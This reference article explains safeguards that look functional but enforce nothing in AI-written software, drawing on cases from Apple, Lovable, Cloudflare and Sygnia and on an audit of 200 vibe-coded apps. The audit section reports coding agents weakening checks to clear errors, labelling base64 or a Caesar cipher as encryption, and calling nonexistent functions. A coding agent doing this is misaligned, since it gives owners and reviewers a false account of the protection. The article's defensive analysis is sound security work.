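# Safeguards written by AI that look functional but enforce nothing

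## What is a safeguard that enforces nothing?

In software, a safeguard is code or configuration meant to block, limit or report certain actions. Examples include the password check on a bank's website and the database rule that stops a hospital receptionist from reading psychiatric notes. The US standards institute NIST treats "safeguards" and "security controls" as synonyms, though its definition also covers staff vetting, management rules and the protection of buildings.

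Some safeguards have a sensible name, sit in the right file and include comments explaining their purpose, but don't stop the actions they exist to stop. In this report, an ineffective safeguard is one that is present but does not stop or report the cases it exists for, either on every route or on one that an attacker can use.

Programmers wrote safeguards that enforce nothing long before AI did. Now many people build whole applications by describing them to a coding agent, an AI system that writes, runs and revises code over many steps, and accepting the code with little or no review. Andrej Karpathy named this practice "vibe coding" in early 2025, as *VibeGuard* (2026) recounts. In older kinds of AI-assisted programming, the developer was still responsible for the code and reviewed it, but vibe coding hands a substantial part of that work to the AI, according to *Understanding the (In)Security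 of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026). Ineffective safeguards written by AI are well documented. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) reports that auditors of vibe-coded applications have found security functions that are only placeholders.

Safeguards take several forms. A filter inspects an input or output and decides whether it may pass. A monitor watches activity and raises an alert, but doesn't block anything. Access control is the set of rules and checks that decide who may read or change what. One form, row-level security, works inside the database and decides which rows each user may read or write, so two customers who open the same table of orders each see only their own. The form of a safeguard affects what counts as failure. Because a monitor isn't meant to block attacks, it fails only when it doesn't report one.

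### Missing, beatable, or present without effect

A small online shop has customers log in with an email address and a password. If nobody wrote a password check, the safeguard is missing, and anyone who types in a customer's email address gets into that customer's account.

Now suppose the shop has a proper check, which compares the typed password with the stored record and rejects a wrong one. A thief can still get past this working safeguard by tricking a customer into revealing the password.

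Finally, suppose the shop's code contains a function for verifying passwords, with a comment that describes what it does. The login page runs it at every attempt, but it returns "valid" whatever the visitor typed. This safeguard is present but has no effect. A thief can get in as easily as if there were no check, even though the code looks like a proper check to somebody skimming it. A beatable check would take the thief some work to get past. A reviewer with a list of requirements may notice a missing check, but this function appears to meet the requirement.

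Every safeguard lets something through, but one that enforces nothing fails even in the ordinary case. A login check exists to turn away people who do not know the password, so it is ineffective if it accepts a wrong one. Accepting a stolen password does not make it ineffective, because the check has no way to detect the theft. NIST's *security control assessment* entry sets a similar standard, under which assessors are to determine how far controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". An inventory that records only whether each control exists is not enough to establish any of these.

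MITRE, a US non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of software weaknesses, uses slightly different categories. *CWE-693*, its entry on failed protection mechanisms, separates "missing" mechanisms, "insufficient" ones that stop some attacks but not all those they were meant to stop, and "ignored" ones that the developer uses in the product but has not applied on some path through the code. The empty password function fits none of these well, because it exists, provides no partial defence, and was applied by the developer. In its April 2026 edition, *CWE-693* still notes that nobody has studied the failures of protection mechanisms comprehensively.

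### Six kinds of ineffective safeguard

The following classification is this reference's own. It sorts ineffective safeguards by the point at which they lose their effect.

- The program never calls the check. A finished password function sits in the code, and the login page opens the account without running it.
- The check runs but cannot refuse. The function returns "valid" for every password.
- The check decides on the wrong grounds. The site opens its administration page to any visitor whose own browser reports that the visitor is an administrator.
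- The check fails open, meaning that it lets an action through when the check itself breaks. The password database stops responding, and the login page admits everyone until it recovers.
- The check covers only some routes. The website demands a password, while the shop's phone app reaches the same accounts without one.
- The alerts reach nobody. A monitor registers ten thousand wrong passwords in an hour and emails a warning to an employee who left last year.

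Trying one wrong password exposes a check that never runs or can't reject anything. The other kinds can pass this test. A check that fails open rejects wrong passwords until something breaks, and a check that covers only the main login route still rejects them there, even though another route is unprotected.

Several of these kinds resemble failures listed in MITRE's catalogue, such as reliance on untrusted inputs, enforcement on the user's own device and poor protection of alternate paths. Failing open has its own entry, *CWE-636*. Designers usually choose it so that the product keeps working when something goes wrong, which keeps administration and support costs down. MITRE says the result is, at the least, "a false sense of security" among administrators. Cybersecurity Help's *#VU125256 Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open') in OpenClaw* (2026) describes a recent case in OpenClaw, an open-source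 AI agent, where a user could install an untrusted plugin even though its security scan had failed. The advisory rates the risk as low.

Alerts that reach nobody are harder to find in public records, partly because outsiders cannot see who reads them. OWASP, a non-profit that ranks the main risks to web applications, says in *A09:2021* (2021) that logging and monitoring are hard to test. Often testers can only interview staff, or stage an attack and ask afterwards whether anyone detected it. The 2025 edition, in the copy at myctrl.tools, lists as a failure alerts that nobody receives or reviews within a reasonable time.

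### A measure of effect

Two numbers describe how well a filter or monitor separates attacks from everything else. The detection rate is the share of attacks it catches. The false-alarm rate is the share of legitimate actions it wrongly flags. Subtracting one from the other gives a single measure, J:

J = detection rate − false-alarm rate

The statistician W. J. Youden proposed J in 1950 for judging medical tests. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) defines it as sensitivity plus specificity minus one. This equals the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, because sensitivity is the detection rate and specificity is one minus the false-alarm rate. A perfect filter scores 1, and a filter that flags legitimate requests at a higher rate than attacks scores below zero.

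Suppose a website receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 are attacks and 9,900 are legitimate, and compare three filters.

| Filter | Attacks caught | Legitimate requests flagged | J | Share of decisions that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 0 of 100 | 0 of 9,900 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 99.0% |
| Blocks everything | 100 of 100 | 9,900 of 9,900 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1.0% |
| Works | 90 of 100 | 198 of 9,900 | 0.90 − 0.02 = 0.88 | 97.9% |

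The filter that passes everything and the filter that blocks everything both score zero because their verdicts do not depend on the request. A filter that flags requests at random also scores zero. If it flags a share p of all traffic, it catches a share p of the attacks and flags a share p of the legitimate requests, so J is p − p = 0. A J of zero therefore means that the verdict carries no information about whether a request is an attack.

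Filters with the same J can do different harm. A filter that blocks everything keeps out customers as well as attackers, so complaints begin within minutes. One that passes everything can stay in place for years because it inconveniences nobody, even though it admits every attacker. Anyone who reports J should therefore also report the two rates.

J also implies a judgement about how serious each kind of error is. *New patient-oriented summary measure of net total gain in certainty* treats J as a fair summary when the two kinds of error are about equally serious. Smits shows that the weighting shifts with how common the condition is, and that J treats the errors as equally serious only when half the cases are positive. In the example above, each missed attack lowers J by 1/100 and each false alarm by 1/9,900. One missed attack therefore counts as much as 99 false alarms, which may be appropriate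 for a bank but absurd for a comment section.

The share of correct decisions, shown in the table's last column, is a misleading measure because it ranks the filter that does nothing above the filter that works. The same problem arose in weather forecasting in 1884, when Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published tornado forecasts that were 96.6% correct overall. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) recounts that G. K. Gilbert replied within two months that forecasting "no tornado" on all 2,803 occasions would have been 98.2% correct. The philosopher C. S. Peirce then proposed a better measure, which was J under another name, 66 years before Youden. According to *Finley Tornados*, CAWCR's teaching page on forecast verification, Finley forecast 28 of the 51 tornadoes and raised 72 false alarms on the 2,752 occasions without one, which gives J = 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523, compared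 with zero for always forecasting "no tornado".

### How this differs from "security theater"

Security theater is a term for measures that make people feel more secure without making them any safer. Barry Popik's *Security Theater* traces the term to Bruce Schneier's book *Beyond Fear* (2003), and CNET's *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater* (2008) also credits Schneier, a security expert, with coining it. The examples in Schneier's *Beyond Security Theater* (2009) include guards who check photo IDs in office lobbies and the National Guard troops who stood in US airports with unloaded guns after the attacks of September 2001.

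The unloaded gun resembles a login check that cannot refuse anyone. But Schneier's definition depends on how people feel when they see the measure, and a safeguard can be ineffective without anyone seeing it. Many ineffective safeguards are in code that no person has ever read, so they reassure nobody. They also don't require anyone to intend a deception, since a typo can produce one.

Security theater can also be worth having. Schneier, in *In Praise of Security Theater*, accepts that it does some good when people are more frightened than the facts warrant, because it brings how safe they feel closer to how safe they are. An empty password function is hard to defend in the same way. An unloaded rifle might still deter an attacker who thinks it is loaded, but a login page that accepts any password lets the attacker in on the first try.

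### An older case: Apple's "goto fail"

A well-known ineffective safeguard came to light in February 2014, in the software of iPhones and Macs. When a device opens an encrypted connection, it has to check that the server is, say, the bank and not an impostor. The server sends a certificate, which anyone can copy, and a temporary key for the session, signed with a private key that only the certificate's rightful owner should hold. The device verifies that signature to confirm that the certificate belongs to the server it is connected to.

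Apple's code for this ran through a series of steps, each followed by an instruction, "goto fail", to jump to the end of the function if the step had failed. In one place the instruction appeared twice in a row. The first copy ran only if the preceding step had failed. The second had no condition, although its indentation suggested one, so the program always jumped to the end and skipped the rest of the verification. The function then returned the result of the last step it had completed, which had succeeded. ImperialViolet's *Apple's SSL/TLS bug* (2014) notes that the signature verification "will never fail".

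*Goto Fail* (2014) explains that an attacker positioned between a user and a website could therefore, under certain conditions, read all of the encrypted traffic. NIST's *CVE-2014-1266* (2014) lists the affected software as versions of iOS 6 and 7, Apple TV software and OS X 10.9, and adds that the attacker could sign with any key or leave out the signature.

The bug belongs to more than one of the six kinds, depending on which code counts as the safeguard. The function ran but could not refuse a bad signature, and its final steps never ran. The protection also covered only some routes, because TLS 1.2, a newer version of the encryption protocol, used a separate function that worked. The attacker could pick any version the device would accept, and a high J on one route does little good if another route scores zero. Connections to legitimate servers worked as usual, so users had no reason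 to suspect anything.

The usual checks were little help. Static analysers look for flaws by reading code without running it, and compilers do some of this work as they translate a program. ImperialViolet tried a stripped-down version of the mistake on two leading compilers with the standard set of warnings switched on. Neither compiler flagged it, though a separate option in one of them would have. A negative test, which passes only if the system refuses a forbidden action, did expose the bug. ImperialViolet set up a web server that presented a genuine certificate but signed with the wrong key, so any device that loaded the page had the bug. Building such a test into routine development was harder because it needed separate software that could send many kinds of invalid handshake.

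Other ways to look for this sort of gap include mutation testing, in which engineers break code on purpose to see whether any test fails, and red-teaming, in which people or AI systems attack a safeguard and adapt to what they find. ImperialViolet favored having colleagues review each change as it goes in, and thought the extra line was an honest editing mistake. Apple's *About the security content of iOS 7.0.6* described the repair as "restoring missing validation steps", although the steps were already in the source code, just below the line that skipped them.

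## Which public cases are documented?

Apple's bug was probably a human editing mistake. But since 2025, researchers and companies have published cases in which an AI system wrote much of the code around a failed safeguard. Three show fairly precisely where the safeguard failed: apps built with Lovable, a login library from Cloudflare, and a financial firm's application that the security company Sygnia tested. This section also covers two similar cases from 2026.

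### Lovable's database rules

Lovable is a company whose service turns a plain-language description into a working website. The sites run mostly in the visitor's browser, and many fetch data directly from Supabase, an outside database service. The browser needs a key to do this, but Supabase makes that key public by design, so the database must restrict access through row-level security, a set of rules for who can access which rows. If those rules are missing or wrong, a visitor can request the whole table of users and get it.

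In March 2025 Matt Palmer, who worked at Lovable's rival Replit, looked at Linkable, a Lovable-built site that turns a LinkedIn profile into a personal website, and found he could read the email addresses of about 500 users. The next day he and a colleague, Kody Low, ran a script over 1,645 projects from Lovable's showcase. Palmer's *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* reports 303 endpoints (addresses at which a program accepts requests) with inadequate row-level security, in 170 of the projects. The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and secret keys for paid services. The script visited only homepages and never logged in, so it could not detect problems deeper in the sites.

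Palmer's count of 170 projects includes both those with no row-level rules and those whose rules were wrong, and he doesn't say how many fell into each group. The count is good evidence of exposed data, but it doesn't show how many apps had rules that looked finished and did nothing.

A clearer example is the "security scan" for users' apps that Lovable released in response in April 2025. According to Palmer, the scan checked only that a row-level policy existed, not whether it was correct or suited the app. A user could therefore get a reassuring result for a database that was still open.

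Palmer went back to Linkable a month after the scan came out. A Lovable employee was maintaining the site, and its rules now seemed to hold for requests from signed-in users, so anyone testing it from an ordinary account would have seen them working. But without signing in, Palmer could read other people's records and add one of his own, falsely marked as paid.

Palmer's report led to an entry in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software flaws, but Lovable disputes who is responsible. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025) marks the entry as disputed and records Lovable's position that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own application's data. The Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE's copy of the entry, *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 and still listed the dispute when it was last updated in April 2026.

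This argument is about who should have fixed the rules and doesn't show that the rules worked. It is also hard to reconcile with what Lovable was telling customers. Albergotti (2025), in *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck*, quotes an April 2025 post in which the company said a site built with its service was "pretty much guaranteed to be secure". The same series of posts recommended a human security review for sensitive data. Albergotti thinks a company like Lovable could reasonably decline to secure its customers' apps, but not while promising that they are secure. Alex Stamos, the security chief at SentinelOne, told him that the underlying design was risky because letting users connect directly to a database can be done correctly but rarely is.

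Palmer's employer had an interest in embarrassing a competitor, but Palmer was not the only person to find the weakness. In April 2025 an engineer at Palantir, a data analysis company, posted that he had spent 47 minutes on several Lovable sites and obtained people's debts, home addresses and secret keys.

Lovable has since changed the scan to run automatically before a user publishes an app and to look for database misconfigurations and gaps in authorization, according to Fla in *Lovable adds automatic security scanning before publishing*. This is better than checking only whether a policy exists, though we can't tell from a description of the checks how many problems the scan catches.

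### A login check that was the wrong way round

A second Lovable case, from February 2026, involved an AI teaching app that the company hosted and featured on its Discover page. The app's login check, meant to keep strangers away from users' data, gave anonymous visitors full access and blocked people who had signed in. The app exposed 18,697 user records, including 4,538 student accounts, according to The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days*. SC Media adds that an attacker could have deleted accounts and sent bulk emails.

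If the check reversed every decision, it stopped none of the people it should have stopped and all of the people it should have admitted. Its J would be 0 − 1 = −1, the lowest possible score and worse than having no check. It is unclear why the check didn't draw complaints within the hour, as one would expect. Perhaps most of the app didn't depend on it.

Taimur Khan, a tech entrepreneur, found this flaw and 15 others, and The Next Web reports that Lovable closed his support ticket without replying. Lovable again answered in the press that users should take more care, according to the headline of TechRadar's *Vibe coding service Lovable accused of hosting malware-ridden apps*. SC Media's explanation of how such flaws arise mentions both AI and human developers, so it isn't certain that an AI wrote the faulty function.

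### Cloudflare's OAuth library

OAuth is a standard that lets people give one program limited access to their account at another service without revealing their password. Once the person agrees, the service sends their browser back to the program's web address with a short-lived code. The program exchanges this code for an access token, which works like a temporary pass.

In 2025, Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, published a library that handles the service's side of this exchange. Kenton Varda, the lead engineer of Cloudflare's Workers platform, built it largely with Anthropic's model Claude. He estimated that the work took a few days and would have taken weeks, perhaps months, by hand (quoted in Willison, 2025). Varda later told the Hacker News user srhtftw that it took about five days of heavy work. According to the library's README, this was emphatically not vibe coding,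 and security experts had checked every line against the relevant standards.

The first failed safeguard concerned the return address. A program registers its permitted addresses in advance, and the service must refuse to send a code anywhere else, or an attacker could have the code sent to their own site. The service should check the address twice, once when the person authorizes the program and again when the program trades its code for a token. According to OSV's *GHSA-4pc9-x2fx-p7vj* (2025), a copy of the security advisory, the library made only the second check. The first is much more important because the service has already sent the code by the time of the second.

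An attacker who lured someone to a malicious website could have stolen that person's credentials and impersonated them. The attack also required that the victim had previously authorized a program on the same service and that the service approved repeat requests automatically. The library left automatic approval up to the developers who used it, and many applications allow it. The advisory rates the flaw as medium severity.

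The second failure involved a backup protection called PKCE. At the start of the exchange, the program makes up a secret, and it must later prove that it holds this secret to collect the token, so a thief who has only the code gets nothing. The library included PKCE, but a bug let an attacker make the library skip it completely, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-4144* (2025). INCIBE lists the severity as 5.3 (medium) under one version of the standard scoring system and 9.8 (critical) under an older one, so such scores are only a rough guide.

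Cloudflare fixed both flaws and did not contest either. OSV's entry doesn't credit anyone with finding the missing address check, but it includes an unusual note about why the check was missing. In it, Varda says he was well aware of the requirement and thought about it a lot while designing the library, but "flubbed it" by forgetting to make sure the check was in the code.

Claude wrote most of the library, and a model that knew the OAuth standard well could have added the missing check without being asked, since the standard covers it at length. But Varda was directing the work, and he takes the blame. Forgetting to make sure a check is present is as much a reviewer's mistake as a programmer's. The review may also have been lighter than the README suggests, because the project's public history shows one developer adding 21 changes directly to the main version on the first day, with no sign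 that anyone else had reviewed them.

People who write OAuth software by hand make the same mistake, which the advisory describes as well known and basic. Nobody built this library without AI for comparison, so we can't say whether Varda would have remembered the check if he had typed every line. The case is better evidence about review, because an engineer who knew what to look for still published the library without the check.

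### vinext, the framework rebuilt in a week

Cloudflare went much further in its next well-known experiment, vinext, a replacement for the popular website framework Next.js. In *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week*, Faulkner describes directing Claude to build it. The project cost about $1,100 in model fees, and AI wrote almost every line. AI agents also reviewed the changes, and other agents dealt with the reviewers' comments. When Cloudflare announced vinext in February 2026, it called the software experimental but said customers were already using it in production, including a team working on a beta version of the US government site CIO.gov.

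Next.js lets developers write a filter that inspects requests before the site answers them. Developers commonly use it to redirect logged-out visitors to the login page. Existing Next.js sites, including their filters, were supposed to run on vinext without changes.

In three situations the filter didn't protect the site:

- vinext ignored the filter in the finished, public version of some sites if the developer had given it the newer of the names that Next.js accepts. The same filter worked while the developer was building the site.
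- If the file for the filter lacked the function that vinext expected to find there, vinext let requests through unprotected. Next.js stops with an error instead.
- By default, vinext did not run the filter on API routes, the addresses from which programs fetch data. A login rule could guard a page and leave the data behind it open.

The code-review company cubic found the first of these by running thousands of AI agents on vinext for 24 hours. Sanglé-Ferrière (2026) writes in *How we found and fixed a critical auth bypass* that the agents reported hundreds of bugs and security issues, and that cubic sent Cloudflare a fix for this one. The second turned up in the follow-up work. Faulkner, writing on GitHub as southpolesteve, said in *Systematic audit of Next.js test suite (file-by-file)* that the filter had "silently failed open" while the project's records counted that feature as covered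 by tests. The security company Hacktron reported the third, which Pedhapati and Jaiswal list in *Vibe-Hacking Cloudflare’s vinext* among 24 findings that they validated by hand, out of 45 that their AI tool had produced.

All of these outsiders had something to gain. Cubic and Hacktron sell AI tools that look for bugs. The head of Vercel, the company behind Next.js, announced seven confirmed vulnerabilities on X (@rauchg). Faulkner's account is the most useful because he had no reason to exaggerate a vulnerability in his own project.

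There is less agreement about the cause. Sanglé-Ferrière argues that the model could not have had access to the newer name, because it arrived with Next.js 16, after most models' training data ends. This is hard to accept, because Faulkner says that vinext was built to match Next.js 16 in particular, and that he saw the model reading the internals of Next.js to track down bugs. The information was available to the model even if it wasn't in the training data. Pedhapati and Jaiswal are more cautious about blaming AI, and say that in their audits the first versions written by people are just as fragile. Vinext's instructions for coding agents now require them to search the Next.js tests, including those for missing functions and misspelled names, before writing any code.

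### Sygnia's client

In July 2026 the security company Sygnia published the results of a penetration test, an attack that the target has agreed to. The target was a financial institution with about $2 billion in client assets, according to Tarre (2026), in *Sygnia finds AI onboarding flaw exposing client data*. The institution had built an application for signing up new customers, largely with Claude. People often start signing up one day and finish another, before they have an account or a password, so the application needed a way to let them back in.

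The Next Web's *The AI wrote every security control. It skipped the question underneath* lists the security controls in Claude's solution, which included expiring access tokens, limits on how often anyone could make requests, audit logs and detection of suspicious activity. These controls were supposed to ensure that applicants could reopen only their own forms.

The flaw was in how the application decided to issue a token. It accepted an applicant's identifier, a long string of characters that marks one record in the database, as proof of being that applicant. This was like a bank opening a safe-deposit box for anyone who knew its number, even if it logged each visit and limited it to an hour. A person with someone else's identifier could access names, contact details, financial information, Social Security numbers and identity checks, as well as the details of co-applicants, who were in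 the system only because another person had named them.

The other measures did little about this. An expiring token still works until it expires, and a log can help investigators afterwards but doesn't stop anyone. The Next Web quotes Sygnia as concluding that "the controls were wrapped around the wrong trust decision".

Sygnia found the flaw by having a language model search parts of the client's code for this type of error, which conventional scanners are poor at spotting. It announced the finding alongside a new commercial service for AI security. Sygnia did not name the client, and The Next Web points out that nobody can independently verify the report and that no other firm has described the case. Nobody has publicly disputed the finding, but only because outsiders have nothing to examine.

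The Next Web also doesn't say how easily an attacker could have obtained one of these identifiers, which are normally too long to guess. It might have been easy if they appeared in shared links or emails, or very hard if they never left the bank's systems. The design was wrong either way, because an identifier isn't a password and other programmers would have no reason to keep it secret. But Sygnia's description of the flaw as "critical" rests on facts that only Sygnia and its client have.

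### What the cases share, and what they can't show

Set against the six kinds of ineffective safeguard, the cases look like this.

| Safeguard | Where it lost its effect | What still worked |
|---|---|---|
| Linkable's database rules, on re-test | Covered only some routes | Rules for signed-in users |
| Lovable's first security scan | Decided on the wrong grounds | Noticing that a policy was absent |
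| Teaching app's login check | Fits none of the six: its verdicts were reversed | Nothing, as far as the reports show |
| Cloudflare's return-address check | Covered only one of two steps | The later check |
| Cloudflare's PKCE protection | Covered only some routes, since an attacker could have it skipped | The check, when the library ran it |
| vinext's request filter | Never called, failed open, or covered only some routes | The filter during development |
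| Sygnia's client's tokens | Decided on the wrong grounds | Expiry, rate limits and logs |

In nearly every row, part of the safeguard worked. Most were real checks with one wrong condition or one route left open, and none was as bare as the password function that accepts anything. This makes the failures harder to notice than an empty function. Someone who tried something obviously forbidden, such as opening a private vinext page during development, would have been blocked.

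Palmer found flaws by sending requests that the site's designers hadn't planned for, while Cubic, Hacktron and Sygnia had AI models search finished code for ways in. In several of these cases, AI was used both to build the software and to look for holes in it, and the models that looked for holes did rather well.

But a handful of cases can't show how often AI writes safeguards like these. Each became public because somebody looked for it and had a reason, often commercial, to publish. The cases leave out flaws that companies found and quietly fixed, as well as flaws nobody has found yet. Palmer's scan is the only one of these sources that gives the total number examined, and its sample came from a single company's showcase.

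These cases also cannot show that AI is worse than people at writing working safeguards, because none includes a comparison with similar software that people wrote by hand. People make this kind of error too. Apple's programmers, for example, disabled a signature check without any help from AI.

Almost all of the cases collected here concern access to websites and their data, where an outsider can test a safeguard by sending it a request. None involves a monitor whose alerts reached nobody, a failure that outsiders seldom see.

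## How common are they in AI-written applications, and how do they arise?

Nobody seems to have counted ineffective safeguards in AI-written software. The closest thing is an audit by Deng and colleagues, who looked for vulnerabilities of every kind in 200 vibe-coded applications on the public internet and tried to work out how each vulnerability arose. They confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities, and 91% of the applications had at least one. Some came from safeguards that enforced nothing, but more came from missing safeguards.

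### How the audit worked

The study's figures changed between its two versions. In the current version, the researchers collected 9,041 vibe-coded applications, audited 200 live ones, and narrowed 11,150 raw reports down to 1,186 confirmed vulnerabilities. In the earlier version, they collected 10,517 applications, also audited 200, and narrowed 9,353 raw reports down to 1,471 vulnerabilities. The share of affected applications barely changed, from 90% to 91%.

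The earlier version describes how the researchers found vibe-coded projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Such projects aren't labelled, so the researchers searched for traces that coding agents leave behind, such as the settings folder that Claude Code creates. They kept a project only if AI had made the first recorded change and accounted for more than 85% of both the changes and the lines of code. Some agents sign their changes. For unsigned changes, the researchers went by the style of the attached message, and counted emoji, tidy bullet lists and unusual detail as signs of AI. This is probably right most of the time, though some people write like that too.

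About 94% of the projects were web applications, and nearly 12% of those had a working public address. The median project had 8,351 lines of code, and the median time between a project's first and last changes was under ten days, which leaves little time for anyone to read the code.

Claude Code and GitHub Copilot each examined every audited application with two sets of security instructions, making four AI audits per application. An AI model merged duplicate reports and discarded reports that nobody could act on. An AI agent then traced whether a visitor's input could reach each flaw and tried to build a harmless probe for the live site. Finally, two of the researchers checked the code and the site themselves, and a flaw counted only if both judged it exploitable.

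This is much stricter than counting everything a scanner reports. The two researchers' agreement was 0.87 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But in the earlier version they rejected only 42 of the 1,513 candidates that reached them. The AI filter may have been very good, or people may tend to accept a well-written AI report. The current version confirms 11% of its raw reports, down from 16%, so the filtering may have become stricter.

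The audit also can't include flaws that all four AI audits missed. It covers only public code with traces of two particular tools, so its findings may not apply to code written inside a bank.

It also has no matching set of applications written by people. Deng and colleagues use OWASP's industry figures instead. In the earlier version, 75.5% of the applications had broken access control, compared with 3.74% in OWASP's data. The true difference could be much smaller than twentyfold, because the figures come from different kinds of testing, and four AI audits followed by manual checks will probably find more than an average industry test.

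### Eight failure modes

To explain the vulnerabilities, two of the researchers read the faulty code, the changes that produced it and any nearby comments. They wrote down a reason for each case, then merged overlapping reasons, leaving eight "failure modes".

| Failure mode | What went wrong | Current version | Earlier version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden security rules | The code breaks a rule that nobody had stated | 658 | 646 |
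| Demo-oriented design | The design includes an insecure stand-in, because the application only has to look as if it works | 174 | 237 |
| Incomplete change propagation | A protection reaches some parts of the code but not others | 110 | 185 |
| Forgotten obligations | A task marked as unfinished stays unfinished | 50 | 102 |
| Hallucination | The security code relies on something that doesn't exist | 13 | 9 |
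| Function-fix side effects, user-dependent security and insecure instructions | A repair weakens a check, a user skips a step, or the instructions are themselves unsafe | 181 | 292 |
| Total | | 1,186 | 1,471 |

These counts are best treated as rough estimates, because why a flaw exists is harder to establish than whether it exists, and the counts changed a lot between versions. The count of forgotten obligations fell by half, while the count of hidden security rules rose slightly even though the total fell by a fifth.

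The plainest example of a login that enforces nothing comes from a forgotten obligation. In one application, the sign-in code receives an email address and a password, looks up the account, and logs the visitor in without checking the password, much like the imaginary shop whose password function always returned "valid". According to a comment in the code, password verification will be added once the users table has a password field. The comment ends "For now, just log them in." Nobody added the check, and the application went live.

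The note in this code would show a programmer the problem within seconds of opening the file. A visitor, or an owner who doesn't read code, would presumably see an ordinary login form. The researchers identified this failure mode by such notes, which programmers often mark "TODO" or "FIXME". An unfinished check without a note would have ended up in another category, so 50 probably undercounts the security work that somebody meant to finish.

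In demo-oriented design, by contrast, nobody planned to replace the stand-in. One application stores secret access tokens for its users' accounts at other services. It passes them to a function named "securelyStoreTokens", which calls another named "encrypt". That function only applies base64, which rewrites data in 64 ordinary characters so that it can pass through systems designed for text. Anyone can reverse it without a key. The application then puts the result in the browser's local storage, where any script running on the page can read it. The code includes a comment that the method is for a demo.

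Both functions have reassuring names, and the stored text looks scrambled at a glance. This approach would be reasonable in a demo that used made-up data. The group also includes fixed demo keys and placeholder permission rules. In the earlier version, the researchers rated 84% of the group high or critical in severity.

In incomplete change propagation, the check itself is often sound, but the agent doesn't apply it everywhere it's needed. In the study's example, an agent added a check for an API key (a kind of password for programs) to a newly created group of addresses but left eleven older addresses open. Agents also add new routes that skip a protection the rest of the application already has. Several of the public cases have this pattern, including vinext's request filter.

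It isn't always clear whether to call this an ineffective safeguard. If the eleven open addresses lead to the same data as the guarded ones, the new check stops nobody, because an attacker will use an old address. If they do something else, the new check works and eleven others are missing. The study's count of 110 doesn't separate these two situations.

Hallucination, in which an AI model makes something up and presents it as fact, is the smallest of the groups, but it best fits the idea of an ineffective safeguard. In the study's example, code meant to encrypt stored secrets calls a function that doesn't exist in Node.js, the system that runs the code. Every call fails, but the surrounding code catches the error, so the application keeps working and saves the secrets unencrypted.

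Most invented functions don't last, because they visibly break something during testing and somebody fixes them. Deng and colleagues point out that the ones left in their data caused no obvious error. Those are unusually hard to notice, so the 13 cases may matter more than their number suggests. Unlike the login whose comments acknowledge the flaw, this code looks finished even to a programmer who reads it, unless they know the library well.

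The three failure modes in the table's last full row are more mixed. Function-fix side effects arise when an agent clears an error by weakening a check. In user-dependent security, the application relies on a step that its owner doesn't know about. For example, one agent wrote database backups into the project folder and assumed the owner would keep them out of the public copy, but the owner published them.

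Insecure instructions are rare, with 11 cases in the earlier version. In one, a project's written guide told the agent to protect a secret key with a Caesar cipher so that the key could safely go into public code. This cipher shifts each character a place or two along the alphabet and offers little protection today. The agent followed the guide and labelled the result "encrypted". Deng and colleagues could spot such instructions only when they survived in the project's files, so the real number is probably higher.

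### A rough ceiling

Four of the failure modes regularly leave something that resembles a safeguard: incomplete change propagation, forgotten obligations, demo-oriented design and hallucination. Adding them up gives

110 + 50 + 174 + 13 = 347

or 29% of the 1,186 vulnerabilities. That is fewer than two per audited application. The sum is this reference's own, and the study didn't count ineffective safeguards as such. The earlier version's figures give 533 of 1,471, or 36%.

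The number of ineffective safeguards is probably well below 347, because every group except hallucination also includes plain omissions. For example, a note that reads "add a permission check here" with no check beneath it is a forgotten obligation, but nobody would mistake it for a safeguard.

Some cases also fall outside the four groups, such as the Caesar cipher and a check that an agent has loosened to clear an error. Counting all 181 vulnerabilities in the other three small groups would raise the total to 528, or 45%, but not all of them are of this sort. So 29% is only a loose ceiling, and a careful recount could land well below it or, less probably, somewhat above.

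The largest group, 55% of the total, is the 658 violations of security rules that nobody had stated. In most of these, the safeguard is missing. In the study's example, an application takes data from an outside source and writes it straight into a web page, without the step that would stop the data from running as code. The file contains nothing that a reviewer could mistake for protection. A minority may contain safeguards that only look functional, because one of the unstated rules is that a server must enforce security checks itself. A check that runs only in the visitor's browser breaks this rule but can look convincing.

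Two of the six kinds of ineffective safeguard rarely appear. In the earlier version, only 14 of the 1,471 vulnerabilities concerned logging and alerts, and 10 concerned badly handled errors, the category that probably includes most checks that fail open. These low counts are weak evidence that such safeguards are rare, because auditors can't see who reads the alerts and have little reason to wait for a database outage to find out whether a check fails open.

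### Why agents write them

*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* describes a loop in which a coding agent runs builds and tests, and the model uses the resulting errors to revise the code and try again. This loop is much better at correcting a login check that turns away legitimate users than one that lets in strangers, because only the first causes errors that somebody sees. Development therefore gives plenty of feedback when a safeguard blocks legitimate use and almost none when it fails to stop an intruder.

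*VibeGuard* makes a similar argument about packaging, the step that determines which files go out with a finished program. According to the paper, developers train and tune code generators to produce code that compiles and passes tests, but neither compilers nor tests detect a secret file included with the rest. It adds that users "specify what to build, not what to exclude". Safeguards also mostly exclude things, so the argument probably applies to them, although it is an argument and not an experimental result.

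Users could make up for this by asking, but they often don't. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) reports on 14 coding sessions in which people worked with an AI assistant. Only two of the participants caught a security problem that nobody had mentioned to them. One noticed that the AI's code for updating a profile took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could pose as another user. The other asked the AI whether there were more security concerns, and it brought up denial-of-service attacks, which flood a site with traffic to knock it offline. The AI already had the relevant knowledge but hadn't volunteered it. Fourteen sessions are too few for a reliable rate.

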